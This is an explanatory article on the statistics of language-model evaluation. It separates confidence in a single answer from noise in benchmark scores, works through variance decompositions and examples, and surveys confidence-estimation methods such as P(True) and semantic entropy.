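# Uncertainty about a single language-model answer and noise in evaluation scores

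## One answer and one score

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers and companies test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading each reply, and report the average result as a score. They may use "uncertainty" to mean either the chance that a particular answer is wrong or how much the score would change if someone repeated the whole test. One can be large while the other is small, even on the same data.

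*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, edit them and run commands. The benchmark pairs each of 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude, which makes 32 test points. The researchers ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, through all 32 points five times in the same configuration. Its overall index, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 67.28, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread, explained below) of only 0.94 points across the five runs.

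Results on individual test points were much less steady. AgentLens includes automatic checks on the finished work, such as whether the project's own tests pass. Fifteen test points passed these checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Someone who saw only one run would know the index to within a point or two, but for half of the test points would have little idea whether to rely on the agent.

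### Questions as rows, runs as columns

A grid makes such results easier to read. Each row is a question, each column is a run, and each cell holds the grade of one answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The numbers in this small grid are invented.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
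| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Question 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Question 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Question 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Score** | 67% | 67% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 63% |

A *question* is any part of a benchmark that gets its own grade, from a multiple-choice item to a programming task that takes an afternoon. An *answer* is one complete attempt at a question. A *run* is one pass of a model through all the questions, with one answer to each, and its *score* is the average grade over all questions, which is the average of one column in the grid. In the notation of *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for models that read images, a(i, r) is the grade of question i in run r. Averaging a(i, r) over r gives the right-hand column of the grid, and averaging it over i gives the bottom row.

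The right-hand column estimates each question's *success probability*, p, which is the share of the model's answers to that question that would be right in the long run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent with a success rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p. If p = 0.9, the model answers correctly in all five runs with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so some of the 15 AgentLens points with a perfect record may well fail in a sixth run.

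A score can hold steady while results on individual tasks change, because the changes go in both directions. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small web-page operations such as moving a slider or picking a date. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, attempted the same 278 tasks twice. It passed 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. In *SWE-agent* (2024), a GPT-4 agent attempted the same set of software repairs six times. Its success rate was between 17.3% and 18.7% in every run, but 32.7% of the repairs succeeded in at least one run.

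The number of results that change between runs depends heavily on the model and the task. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, had ten model set-ups each attempt 28 tasks five times. Of the 280 pairs of set-up and task, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once, and a set-up's number of passes typically varied by about one. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that use a geochemistry simulator. GPT-5.1 got 42 questions right in all four reruns, 40 wrong in all four, and the remaining 118 right in some reruns and wrong in others. Its score also varied between reruns, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

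Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *AutoformBench*. They asked models to write proofs of advanced theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and ran two models three times on 72 problems. For each model, 69 of the 72 problems had the same result all three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43, 44 and 43 problems in its three runs. This is likely because the agents could test each draft with the Lean checker and keep revising, with a budget of up to $200 per problem, so one unlucky draft had little effect on the result.

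These shares are not directly comparable, since more runs give a question more chances to change. A question with p = 0.5 gets both right and wrong answers in half of all pairs of runs, but in 94% of all sets of five. Even so, the geochemistry result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* that sampling variation on right-or-wrong items is usually minimal because most models answer them deterministically. That claim holds for the Lean proofs, but it is not safe to assume for an untested pair of model and benchmark.

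### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. For scores of 60, 62 and 64, the squared distances are 4, 0 and 4. Dividing the sum of these squared distances by 2 (one less than the number of scores, the usual correction for a small sample) gives a variance of 4. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 2 points. Unlike the variance, it is in the same units as the scores.

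The *standard error* of a score is its standard deviation over repetitions of the experiment. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the model has a 0.5 probability of answering each one correctly. A single right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5. If the answers are independent, their variances add, so the number of right answers has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the score is therefore 5 percentage points. With 10,000 such questions, the standard error would be half a percentage point, but each answer would still have a 0.5 probability of being right.

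A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a score of 50% with a standard error of 5 points, that is roughly 40% to 60%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run score.

Researchers usually have to estimate the standard error from one run. For right-or-wrong grading, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. In the paper's invented example, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics problems, so the standard error is 0.7 points and the interval runs from about 64% to 67%.

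That formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger supply. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gets the same standard deviation of 5 in 100 for a model that never changes its answers. The model can answer half of all true-or-false questions of some kind, and each repetition of the evaluation draws 100 new ones. Running the model again on the old questions would reproduce its score exactly, so the standard error would be zero. A standard error is hard to interpret unless its author states whether each repetition uses new answers, new questions or both.

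Averaging several measures into the AgentLens index can hide much of the noise in the pass rate. Among the 16 mixed points, three passed once in five runs, five passed twice, four passed three times and four passed four times. If we use each fraction as the point's success probability p, the values of p(1 − p) add up to 3.28. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 passes per run, or nearly 6 percentage points of the pass rate. The index moved by less than one point because the pass rate is only one of its six measures. The other five are grades from a second language model acting as a judge. Podivilov and colleagues nevertheless attributed 60.5% of the variance of the index to the pass rate. Using the index's 0.94 as the noise in the pass rate would understate that noise by a factor of about six.

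### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.3 at the place where the result belongs, about six answers in ten will contain 7. Miller points out that when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, p is the probability of the right letter, so it is directly available. This doesn't work for long answers, because many different texts can lead to a right result.

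Small differences can also grow over a long answer. The model computes each token from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens, so two attempts that differ in one early word can develop into very different answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration of their coding agents ten times on 500 repairs of real software. Pairs of attempts at the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

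An evaluator can try to remove the randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at temperature zero, although in principle each question should get the same answer every time. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. They point to how servers compute, including rounding, parallel processing and the batching of requests. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. In the same software, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

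Some of the variation in a grid may come from outside the model. In AgentLens the simulated user is also a language model, so a rerun produces new user messages as well as new agent work, and the judge writes new reviews. The grading program in *HEPToolBench 1.2* always gives the same output the same grade, so any change in grade comes from a change in the model's output. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, lists sampling, hardware, the agent's environment and the evaluation procedure among the causes of variation, and criticises the habit of treating models as deterministic functions.

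### Two questions about one grid

A person who has just received a diagnosis, a legal citation or a piece of code from a language model needs to decide whether to use it, discard it or have someone check it. The model's average score across many questions is little help with that decision. An estimate of uncertainty for that one answer is more useful, and researchers can obtain one in several ways, such as asking the model how confident it is or comparing its answers when the same question is repeated.

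The bottom row is about whether a score would hold up if the evaluation were repeated. This matters to someone choosing between two models or deciding whether a change to an agent improved it. Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of a score that rises from 31% to 33% between two single runs. The second run may have been lucky, and knowing which of the 500 answers were doubtful would not by itself show whether it was.

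The success probability p is relevant to both questions but fully answers neither. If p = 0.5 for a question, the model will produce both right and wrong answers to it. A good confidence number would be high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones, but p is the same for all of them. A consistent result can also be wrong. The 40 geochemistry questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong in every rerun added nothing to the observed variation in its score.

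Both lines of research call their subject "uncertainty", which can cause confusion because they use the word differently. In work on single answers, it usually means doubt about whether an answer is correct. In *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it means the precision of a model's measured accuracy, which NIST expresses as a confidence interval.

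| Term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability (p) | Long-run share of a model's answers to one fixed question that are right | Success rate of a task; conditional mean (Miller) |
| Per-answer confidence | A number attached to one answer, meant to express how likely that answer is to be right | Confidence score; uncertainty, with the scale reversed |
| Score noise | How much a score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation, with a statement of what the repetition redraws | Evaluation noise; uncertainty |
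| Run-to-run noise | The part of score noise that comes from new answers to the same questions | Prediction noise (Wang) |
| Question-sampling noise | The part of score noise that comes from having drawn these questions and not others of the same kind | Data noise (Wang) |

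## Choosing the uncertainty a decision needs

Anyone measuring uncertainty should first identify the decision that depends on it, then specify what is fixed and what would vary across repetitions. When a hospital chooses between two models, the models are fixed, but future patients will bring new questions that produce new answers. When a doctor reads one generated diagnosis, both the question and the answer are fixed.

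The diagnosis is already right or wrong, so a probability attached to it has to refer to a group of similar cases, usually all the answers given with the same confidence. A confidence of 80% is accurate if about 80% of the answers given with that confidence are right.

### Decisions about one answer

The simplest use of per-answer confidence is to decide whether to show a person the answer. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the bank Capital One that answers support agents' questions from internal documents. A small second model uses the language model's internal activity to give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Setting the threshold at 0.5 withheld 29.9% of answers and raised the share of displayed answers that were right from 90% to 95%.

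For every 1,000 answers, that threshold cuts the number of wrong answers shown from about 100 to about 35, but it also hides roughly 235 right ones. The bank considers this worthwhile because a wrong answer about someone's account is far worse for it than a missing one. Most of the gain came from withholding the answers with the lowest confidence. A threshold of 0.1 withheld only 14.4% of answers and raised the share of shown answers that were right to 94%.

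Google describes a similar rule for AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, which sometimes shows web links when confidence in the AI response is too low. Users don't see how high that confidence was. *Google Search*, Common Sense Media's outside review of the company's AI search features, reports that testers saw right and wrong answers given with the same apparent confidence. Users therefore can't tell from the wording which answers barely met the confidence threshold.

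An organisation may instead *escalate* doubtful answers to a human reviewer. The number of reviewers usually limits how many answers can be checked, so only the order of the confidence numbers matters. Halving every number would send the same answers to review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which 10% to 30% of a model's answers to financial questions to escalate, with special attention to wrong answers that the model gives confidently. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, methods that used only the model's output caught 7% to 25% of these errors, while methods that used its internal state caught 26% to 40%. Random selection would catch about 20%, so some of the output-based methods did worse than chance.

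These catch rates are also scores, so they have score noise. On TAT-QA, one of the data sets in *Confidently Wrong*, the half that the researchers kept for evaluation contained only 70 to 146 wrong answers. A catch rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points with 70 wrong answers and 3.8 with 146. A company using this evidence to choose between two review methods therefore needs to account for score noise, even though each method ranks single answers.

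*Routing* means choosing which model should handle a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a 2025 document about that model's design and testing, describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router has to choose before any answer exists, so the most relevant quantity is each model's success probability p on the question. OpenAI trains the router partly on measured correctness, and also on users' preferences and when they switch models. The router bases its choice on conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit requests, so any estimate of p is probably implicit.

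A low p for the fast model is not enough reason to use the slow one. If both models have p = 0.2, routing the question to the slow model adds cost without improving the chance of a right answer. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a paper about repairing confidence scores, gives a similar warning about regenerating doubtful answers. Even if the first answer is probably wrong, someone still has to measure how often a second attempt succeeds and what it costs. For review and withholding, the score mainly needs to separate good answers from bad ones where errors would do serious harm. No threshold can separate answers that have the same score.

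### Decisions about a score

Ranking models requires an estimate of the noise in the difference between their scores. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly when the comparison covered only the benchmark's own questions, but not when it extended to the wider population of similar questions. In such cases, whether one model ranks above another depends on which set of questions the ranking is meant to cover.

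A developer deciding whether to accept a change also needs to know the noise in the difference between the scores before and after it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a line that the company added to its coding agent's standing instructions, which told the agent to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the change on April 16. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

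Anthropic gave neither the number of questions in that evaluation nor a standard error. If we read the drop as 3 percentage points, and suppose the evaluation had 500 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 3.2 points. A drop in both models is less likely to be chance than a drop in one, but someone who runs many evaluations will sometimes see one fall by chance. Removing a sentence from the instructions is easy, so it was reasonable to act on weaker evidence than a public claim that one model is better than another would need. The earlier tests show the opposite problem, which is that a noisy evaluation can easily miss a real drop of 3 points.

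Developers also use scores to track progress during training. Wang gives an example with two training runs, A and B, which started from the same model and were evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. B scored higher than A at every step. Wang then simulated new benchmarks by drawing 500 questions at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed. When each model got its own draw, A often came out ahead. Wang also made a *paired comparison*, which uses the difference between the models on each question and so removes the difficulty they share. In this comparison, B's lead was 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual requirement of 1.96. Averaging the results over five consecutive training steps raised it to 3.5 times.

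A training curve reuses the same questions at every step, so it doesn't show question-sampling noise. This mattered little in Wang's example because, after pairing, question-sampling noise was about a sixth of the run-to-run noise. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, question-sampling noise could be larger than run-to-run noise, and a smooth curve would be misleading.

Some companies also compare scores with a threshold before they release a model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) includes "rule-out" evaluations of biological risk, which are meant to show that a model is below the capability level at which company policy requires stricter safeguards. In an invented example, the threshold is 50% and a model scores 45% on 200 questions. The usual standard error is 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 52%. The score is below the threshold,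 but the test does not rule out a long-run score above it.

One tool may need both kinds of uncertainty. *Survey Assist*, a pilot tool from the UK Office for National Statistics, assigns industry codes to people's descriptions of their work. "School" is too vague to code, while "primary school" matches a code directly. A language model judges whether a follow-up question would raise its confidence in the code, a decision that depends on uncertainty about one respondent's answer. The statisticians are also building a module that will regularly run the tool on a fixed set of hand-coded responses. When the supplier updates the language model, they can compare scores from before and after the update, but they need to know how noisy those scores are.

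| Decision | Quantity needed | Held fixed | Redrawn or unknown | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show or withhold an answer | Per-answer confidence, compared with a threshold | Question and answer | Whether this answer is among the right ones at its confidence level | Huang and colleagues |
| Escalate an answer to a person | Order of answers by confidence | Questions, answers and number of reviews | Which of the answers are wrong | *Confidently Wrong* |
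| Route a question to a model | Each model's p on that question | Question and available models | The answer | OpenAI |
| Rank models | Noise in the difference between scores | Models | Answers, and usually questions | Keller and colleagues |
| Accept a change | Noise in the difference before and after | The two versions | Answers, and usually questions | Anthropic on Claude Code |
| Track progress | Noise in differences between training steps or training runs | Saved models | Answers, and questions if the claim is about general ability | Wang |
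| Judge a release threshold | Noise in the score | Model and threshold | Answers, and questions if the risk extends beyond the test | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.1 |

### These questions or questions like these

For most decisions about scores, the evaluator has to choose whether to treat the questions as fixed or as a sample. Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, a model's long-run accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its long-run accuracy on the larger supply of similar questions from which the benchmark could have come. The same observed score can estimate both, but the confidence intervals differ.

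It is sometimes reasonable to care about one fixed set of questions. Wang gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are public and a specific open problem in mathematics. Nobody would object that the second example has a sample of only one problem, because the goal was to solve that problem. With most benchmarks, however, people rarely care about the particular questions, which serve only as a sample of some ability.

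The previous section gave the usual standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), for a score s on n questions. According to NIST, it gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Grades vary partly because some questions are easier than others. A new benchmark could happen to contain more easy questions, which would raise the score, so an interval for generalized accuracy has to allow for this. For benchmark accuracy, the questions stay the same, so only new answers can change the score.

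Wang criticises the confidence intervals reported for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they account only for the noise between runs. Those intervals are suitable for claims about these particular tasks, but they are too narrow if readers take the score as a measure of how well an agent uses a command line.

The same choice arises for anything else that could have been different, including the grader. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models, each with four prompts, rated whether language learners' replies were socially appropriate. When the three models stood for any capable model that could do the rating, the reliability of the combined ratings, on a scale up to 1, was 0.93 for ordering the replies and 0.90 for their absolute ratings. Treating the three models as fixed raised these values to 0.98 and 0.96, although the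 ratings were identical. The higher values are correct only for a narrower claim about the ratings these three models would give.

For the survey tool, benchmark accuracy is enough to see whether an update changed the results on the hand-coded responses. To estimate how many of next year's respondents the tool will code correctly, we need generalized accuracy. The estimate also depends on whether those respondents describe their work in ways similar to the hand-coded responses.

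### The law of total variance

A short derivation shows exactly how much of the usual standard error comes from each source. Choose a question at random, let the model answer it once, and grade the answer 1 or 0. The average grade over all questions and answers is p̄, the average success probability. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, each grade equals its own square, so the average square is also p̄. The variance of a grade is therefore

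p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄).

Now add the average of p² across questions and subtract it again:

p̄ − p̄² = [average of p² − p̄²] + [p̄ − average of p²].

The first bracket is the variance of p across questions. The second is the average of p − p², which is the same as the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer to a fixed question. This gives the *law of total variance* for right-or-wrong grades:

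**p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p).**

For a score on n independent questions, dividing each term by n gives a squared standard error. The first term on the right is then the question-sampling noise, the second is the run-to-run noise, and the left side is the total noise. Miller uses the same law to work out what happens when a model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the grades. Only the second term shrinks:

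(standard error)² = [variance of p + average of p(1 − p)/K] / n.

The total depends only on p̄, so an evaluator can estimate it from a single run. The division into two parts depends on how p varies between questions, which an evaluator cannot estimate from one graded answer per question. A question graded 1 could have p = 1 or p = 0.5, for example. An evaluator who needs an interval for benchmark accuracy therefore has to collect at least two answers to each question, or use the model's token probabilities where they give p directly.

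In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. "Penguins in a Table" asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. Using a statistical model, NIST found that results on each table question were more consistent than results on each fallacy question, but varied more from one question to the next.

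Lowering the temperature can turn run-to-run noise into question-sampling noise. Miller gives the example of a hypothetical true-or-false test where p, the model's probability of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p, which is the question-sampling noise, is 1/12. The average of p(1 − p), which is the run-to-run noise, is 1/6, so the total is 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every p above 0.5 becomes 1 and every p below 0.5 becomes 0. Run-to-run noise falls to zero, but the variance of p triples to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Wang found a similar shift when comparing real models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about what short programs do. Run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was similar at both.

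### Two models that score 50%

Models that behave very differently can have the same standard error. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each have a long-run score of 50% on 100 questions. The *coin-flip model* has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly (p = 0.5). The *all-or-nothing model* always answers 50 of the questions correctly (p = 1) and always gets the other 50 wrong (p = 0).

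| | Coin-flip model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of p across questions | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Run-to-run standard error | 5 points | 0 points |
| Question-sampling standard error | 0 points | 5 points |
| Total standard error | 5 points | 5 points |
| AUROC of ideal question-level confidence | 0.5 | 1 |

If both models attempt the same 100 questions again, the coin-flip model will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the all-or-nothing model will score exactly 50%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, both scores will have a standard error of 5 points. The usual standard error is therefore right for both models' generalized accuracy, but it is right for benchmark accuracy only with the coin-flip model.

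Collecting 25 answers to each question would reduce the coin-flip model's standard error from 5 points to 1. This wouldn't help with the all-or-nothing model, because it would give the same answer each time. Reducing its standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 different questions.

Suppose someone knows p exactly for every question and uses it as the confidence in each answer. This is the best possible confidence that depends only on the question. The *AUROC* is a common measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

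For the all-or-nothing model, the AUROC is 1. A system that shows only the answers with confidence 1 will show 50 answers, all right. For the coin-flip model, every answer has confidence 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold shows either all the answers or none. The confidence is still accurate, because half of the answers are right, but it is useless for choosing among them. To do better, the system would have to examine the answers themselves, for example by running the model's code.

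### A benchmark of 200 questions

Most real models fall between these extremes. In an invented benchmark of 200 questions, a model answers each question five times. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the share of right answers to each question as its true p, although five answers are too few to establish it.

| Number of questions | Right answers out of five | p | Do all five answers agree? |
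|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 40 | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | Yes, on the same wrong answer |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | No |

The score is (100 × 1 + 40 × 0.6) / 200, or 62%. The total variance of one grade is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. Only the 40 mixed questions contribute to the average of p(1 − p), which is 40 × 0.24 / 200 = 0.048. The variance of p across questions is the remainder, 0.1876. Dividing each variance by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard errors for one run. The standard errors for the average of five runs use 0.048 / 5 in place of 0.048.

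| Standard error | One run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Question-sampling | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Total | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |

The squares of the standard errors add, so the total depends mostly on the larger one. Collecting five times as many answers cut the run-to-run noise by more than half but lowered the total standard error only from 3.4 to 3.1 points. For one run, the 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 65% for benchmark accuracy and 55% to 69% for generalized accuracy.

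The choice of uncertainty can decide a ranking. Suppose a second model with similar noise averages 65% over five runs on the same 200 questions. The run-to-run standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the second model's 3-point lead is very unlikely to come from random variation in the answers. The second model has higher benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on these questions. The difference in generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on questions like these, is less certain. Its standard error could be as large as 4.4 points if the questions that are hard for one model are unrelated to those that are hard for the other, and the lead would then be weak evidence that the second model is better. The standard error would be smaller if the same questions are hard for both models, which a paired comparison can show.

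A user who has to judge a single answer might ask the question several times and see how often the answers agree. Here all five answers agree on 145 questions, including 100 that the model always gets right and 45 on which it repeats one wrong answer. When all five agree, the answer is therefore right 69% of the time. On the other 55 questions, 44% of the answers are right. Agreement is some help in choosing which answers to trust, but users shouldn't treat it as near certainty.

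Real models also repeat errors in this way. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. The 45 in the example is an assumption, and the 200 × 5 grid of grades would look the same with any other number, because a grade of 0 does not record which wrong answer the model gave.

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows that the standard error and the agreement rate carry separate information.

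| Version of the example | Questions with full agreement | Share right among these | Score | Total standard error, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 145 of 200 | 69% | 62% | 3.4 points |
| All 60 failures repeat one wrong answer | 160 of 200 | 63% | 62% | 3.4 points |
| No failure repeats one wrong answer | 100 of 200 | 100% | 62% | 3.4 points |
| The 45 repeated wrong answers are right instead | 145 of 200 | 100% | 84.5% | 2.6 points |
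| Four times as many questions of each type | 580 of 800 | 69% | 62% | 1.7 points |

In the first three versions, the standard error stays at 3.4 points, while the accuracy of a fully agreed answer ranges from 63% to 100%. A user who knew only the standard error could not tell whether to trust such an answer. In the last version, quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error but does not make an agreed answer more reliable.

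The agreement rate is equally unhelpful to someone who wants the standard error. It is 72.5% in the original and in the last two versions, but the standard error is different in each. The fourth version has the same agreement pattern as the original on every question, and only grading the answers against a key shows that the model scores 84.5% in one and 62% in the other.

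## Estimating how likely one answer is to be right

Methods for estimating confidence in an answer differ in what they need from the model. Some need only its text. Others need the probability of each token, which a company selling access to the model may not provide, or the model's *internal activations*, the numbers it computes while producing each token. An evaluator usually has to run the model on their own machines to record activations. The methods also differ in how much computation they take, which depends mostly on how many extra answers the model has to write.

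| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | Token probabilities | Almost none | How likely the model was to write this exact text |
| Stated percentage | Text | A few tokens or one short request | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is |
| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short request | How far the model favours "true" over "false" when shown the answer |
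| Agreement | Text | Several more answers | How often repeated answers match |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and token probabilities in some versions | Several more answers and a comparison of their meanings | How widely the meanings of repeated answers spread |
| Classifier on activations | Activations and graded examples | Almost none after training | How far the activations resemble those behind earlier right answers |
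| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | Answers from the other models | Whether other models give the same answer |
| Conformal prediction | A score from another method and graded examples | Almost none beyond that score | Which answers to keep so that the right one is usually among them |

### The probability of the words

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Twenty such tokens give 0.12, although the longer answer is not obviously more likely to be wrong. A common correction is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. This correction assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that the correction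 has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

A bigger problem is that a model can split an answer's probability between different wordings. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that splits it between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Neither sentence can then have a high probability, even though the model assigns nearly all its probability to Paris being the capital.

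Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the letter probabilities of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were close to its accuracy on a wide range of such questions. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model became less accurate and its probabilities less reliable.

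### Asking the model

The simplest method for free-text answers is to ask the model for the probability, as a percentage, that its answer is right. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had three *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before the final answer, give a number from 0 to 100 along with each answer. The method works with any model that can follow the instruction, but the percentage is generated text and isn't calculated from the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

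Kadavath and colleagues instead showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability the model gave to "(A)". They call this probability P(True). The method requires token probabilities, but the model doesn't have to state its confidence in words.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%, so it was not very informative. It improved when the prompt first listed five of the model's own sampled answers. In one example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe was the third US president after seeing a list that contains Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice. The list helped clearly on short answers and less on long mathematical solutions and programs. Models also had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging options written by people. This may be because the wrong answers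 a model produces are ones to which it already assigns high probability.

### Before the answer and after it

P(True) applies to one particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled known and 10 labelled unknown. The target was thus the share of sampled answers that were right, an estimate of the success probability p.

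A perfect P(IK) equals p whichever answer the model then gives, while P(True) can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. P(IK) therefore suits routing, and P(True) suits deciding whether to show an answer. Most methods, like P(True), estimate confidence after the model has answered. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) classes both stated percentages and methods based on repeated answers as "answer-first".

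P(IK) depends on the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training. It rose when Kadavath and colleagues added a source text containing the answer to the prompt. It can also be high because random guesses are often right. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, take the most common answer and use its share of the answers as the confidence. This is easy when the answers are letters or numbers. When they are free text, a second model has to judge how similar each pair is in meaning.

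*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 methods, describes two widely used ways to combine these pairwise judgements. *Deg* is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. *EigV* uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. The result is in effect a count of distinct meanings, which can be fractional when answers partly overlap.

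Suppose a model answers a question ten times and the answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The most common answer has a share of 70%. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, 7² + 2² + 1² = 54 of the 100 ordered pairs match, so Deg is 0.46 and EigV is 3.

Repeated answers take a lot of computation with reasoning models, because each one needs its own chain of reasoning. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. They also found that agreement between answers is less informative for these models. When they gave one model, gpt-oss-20b, the same token budget for short answers and for long reasoning, agreement separated right from wrong answers much less well with long reasoning. This is probably because a long chain of reasoning already tries and discards several candidate answers, so less of the uncertainty appears as differences between attempts.

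### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy of the groups.

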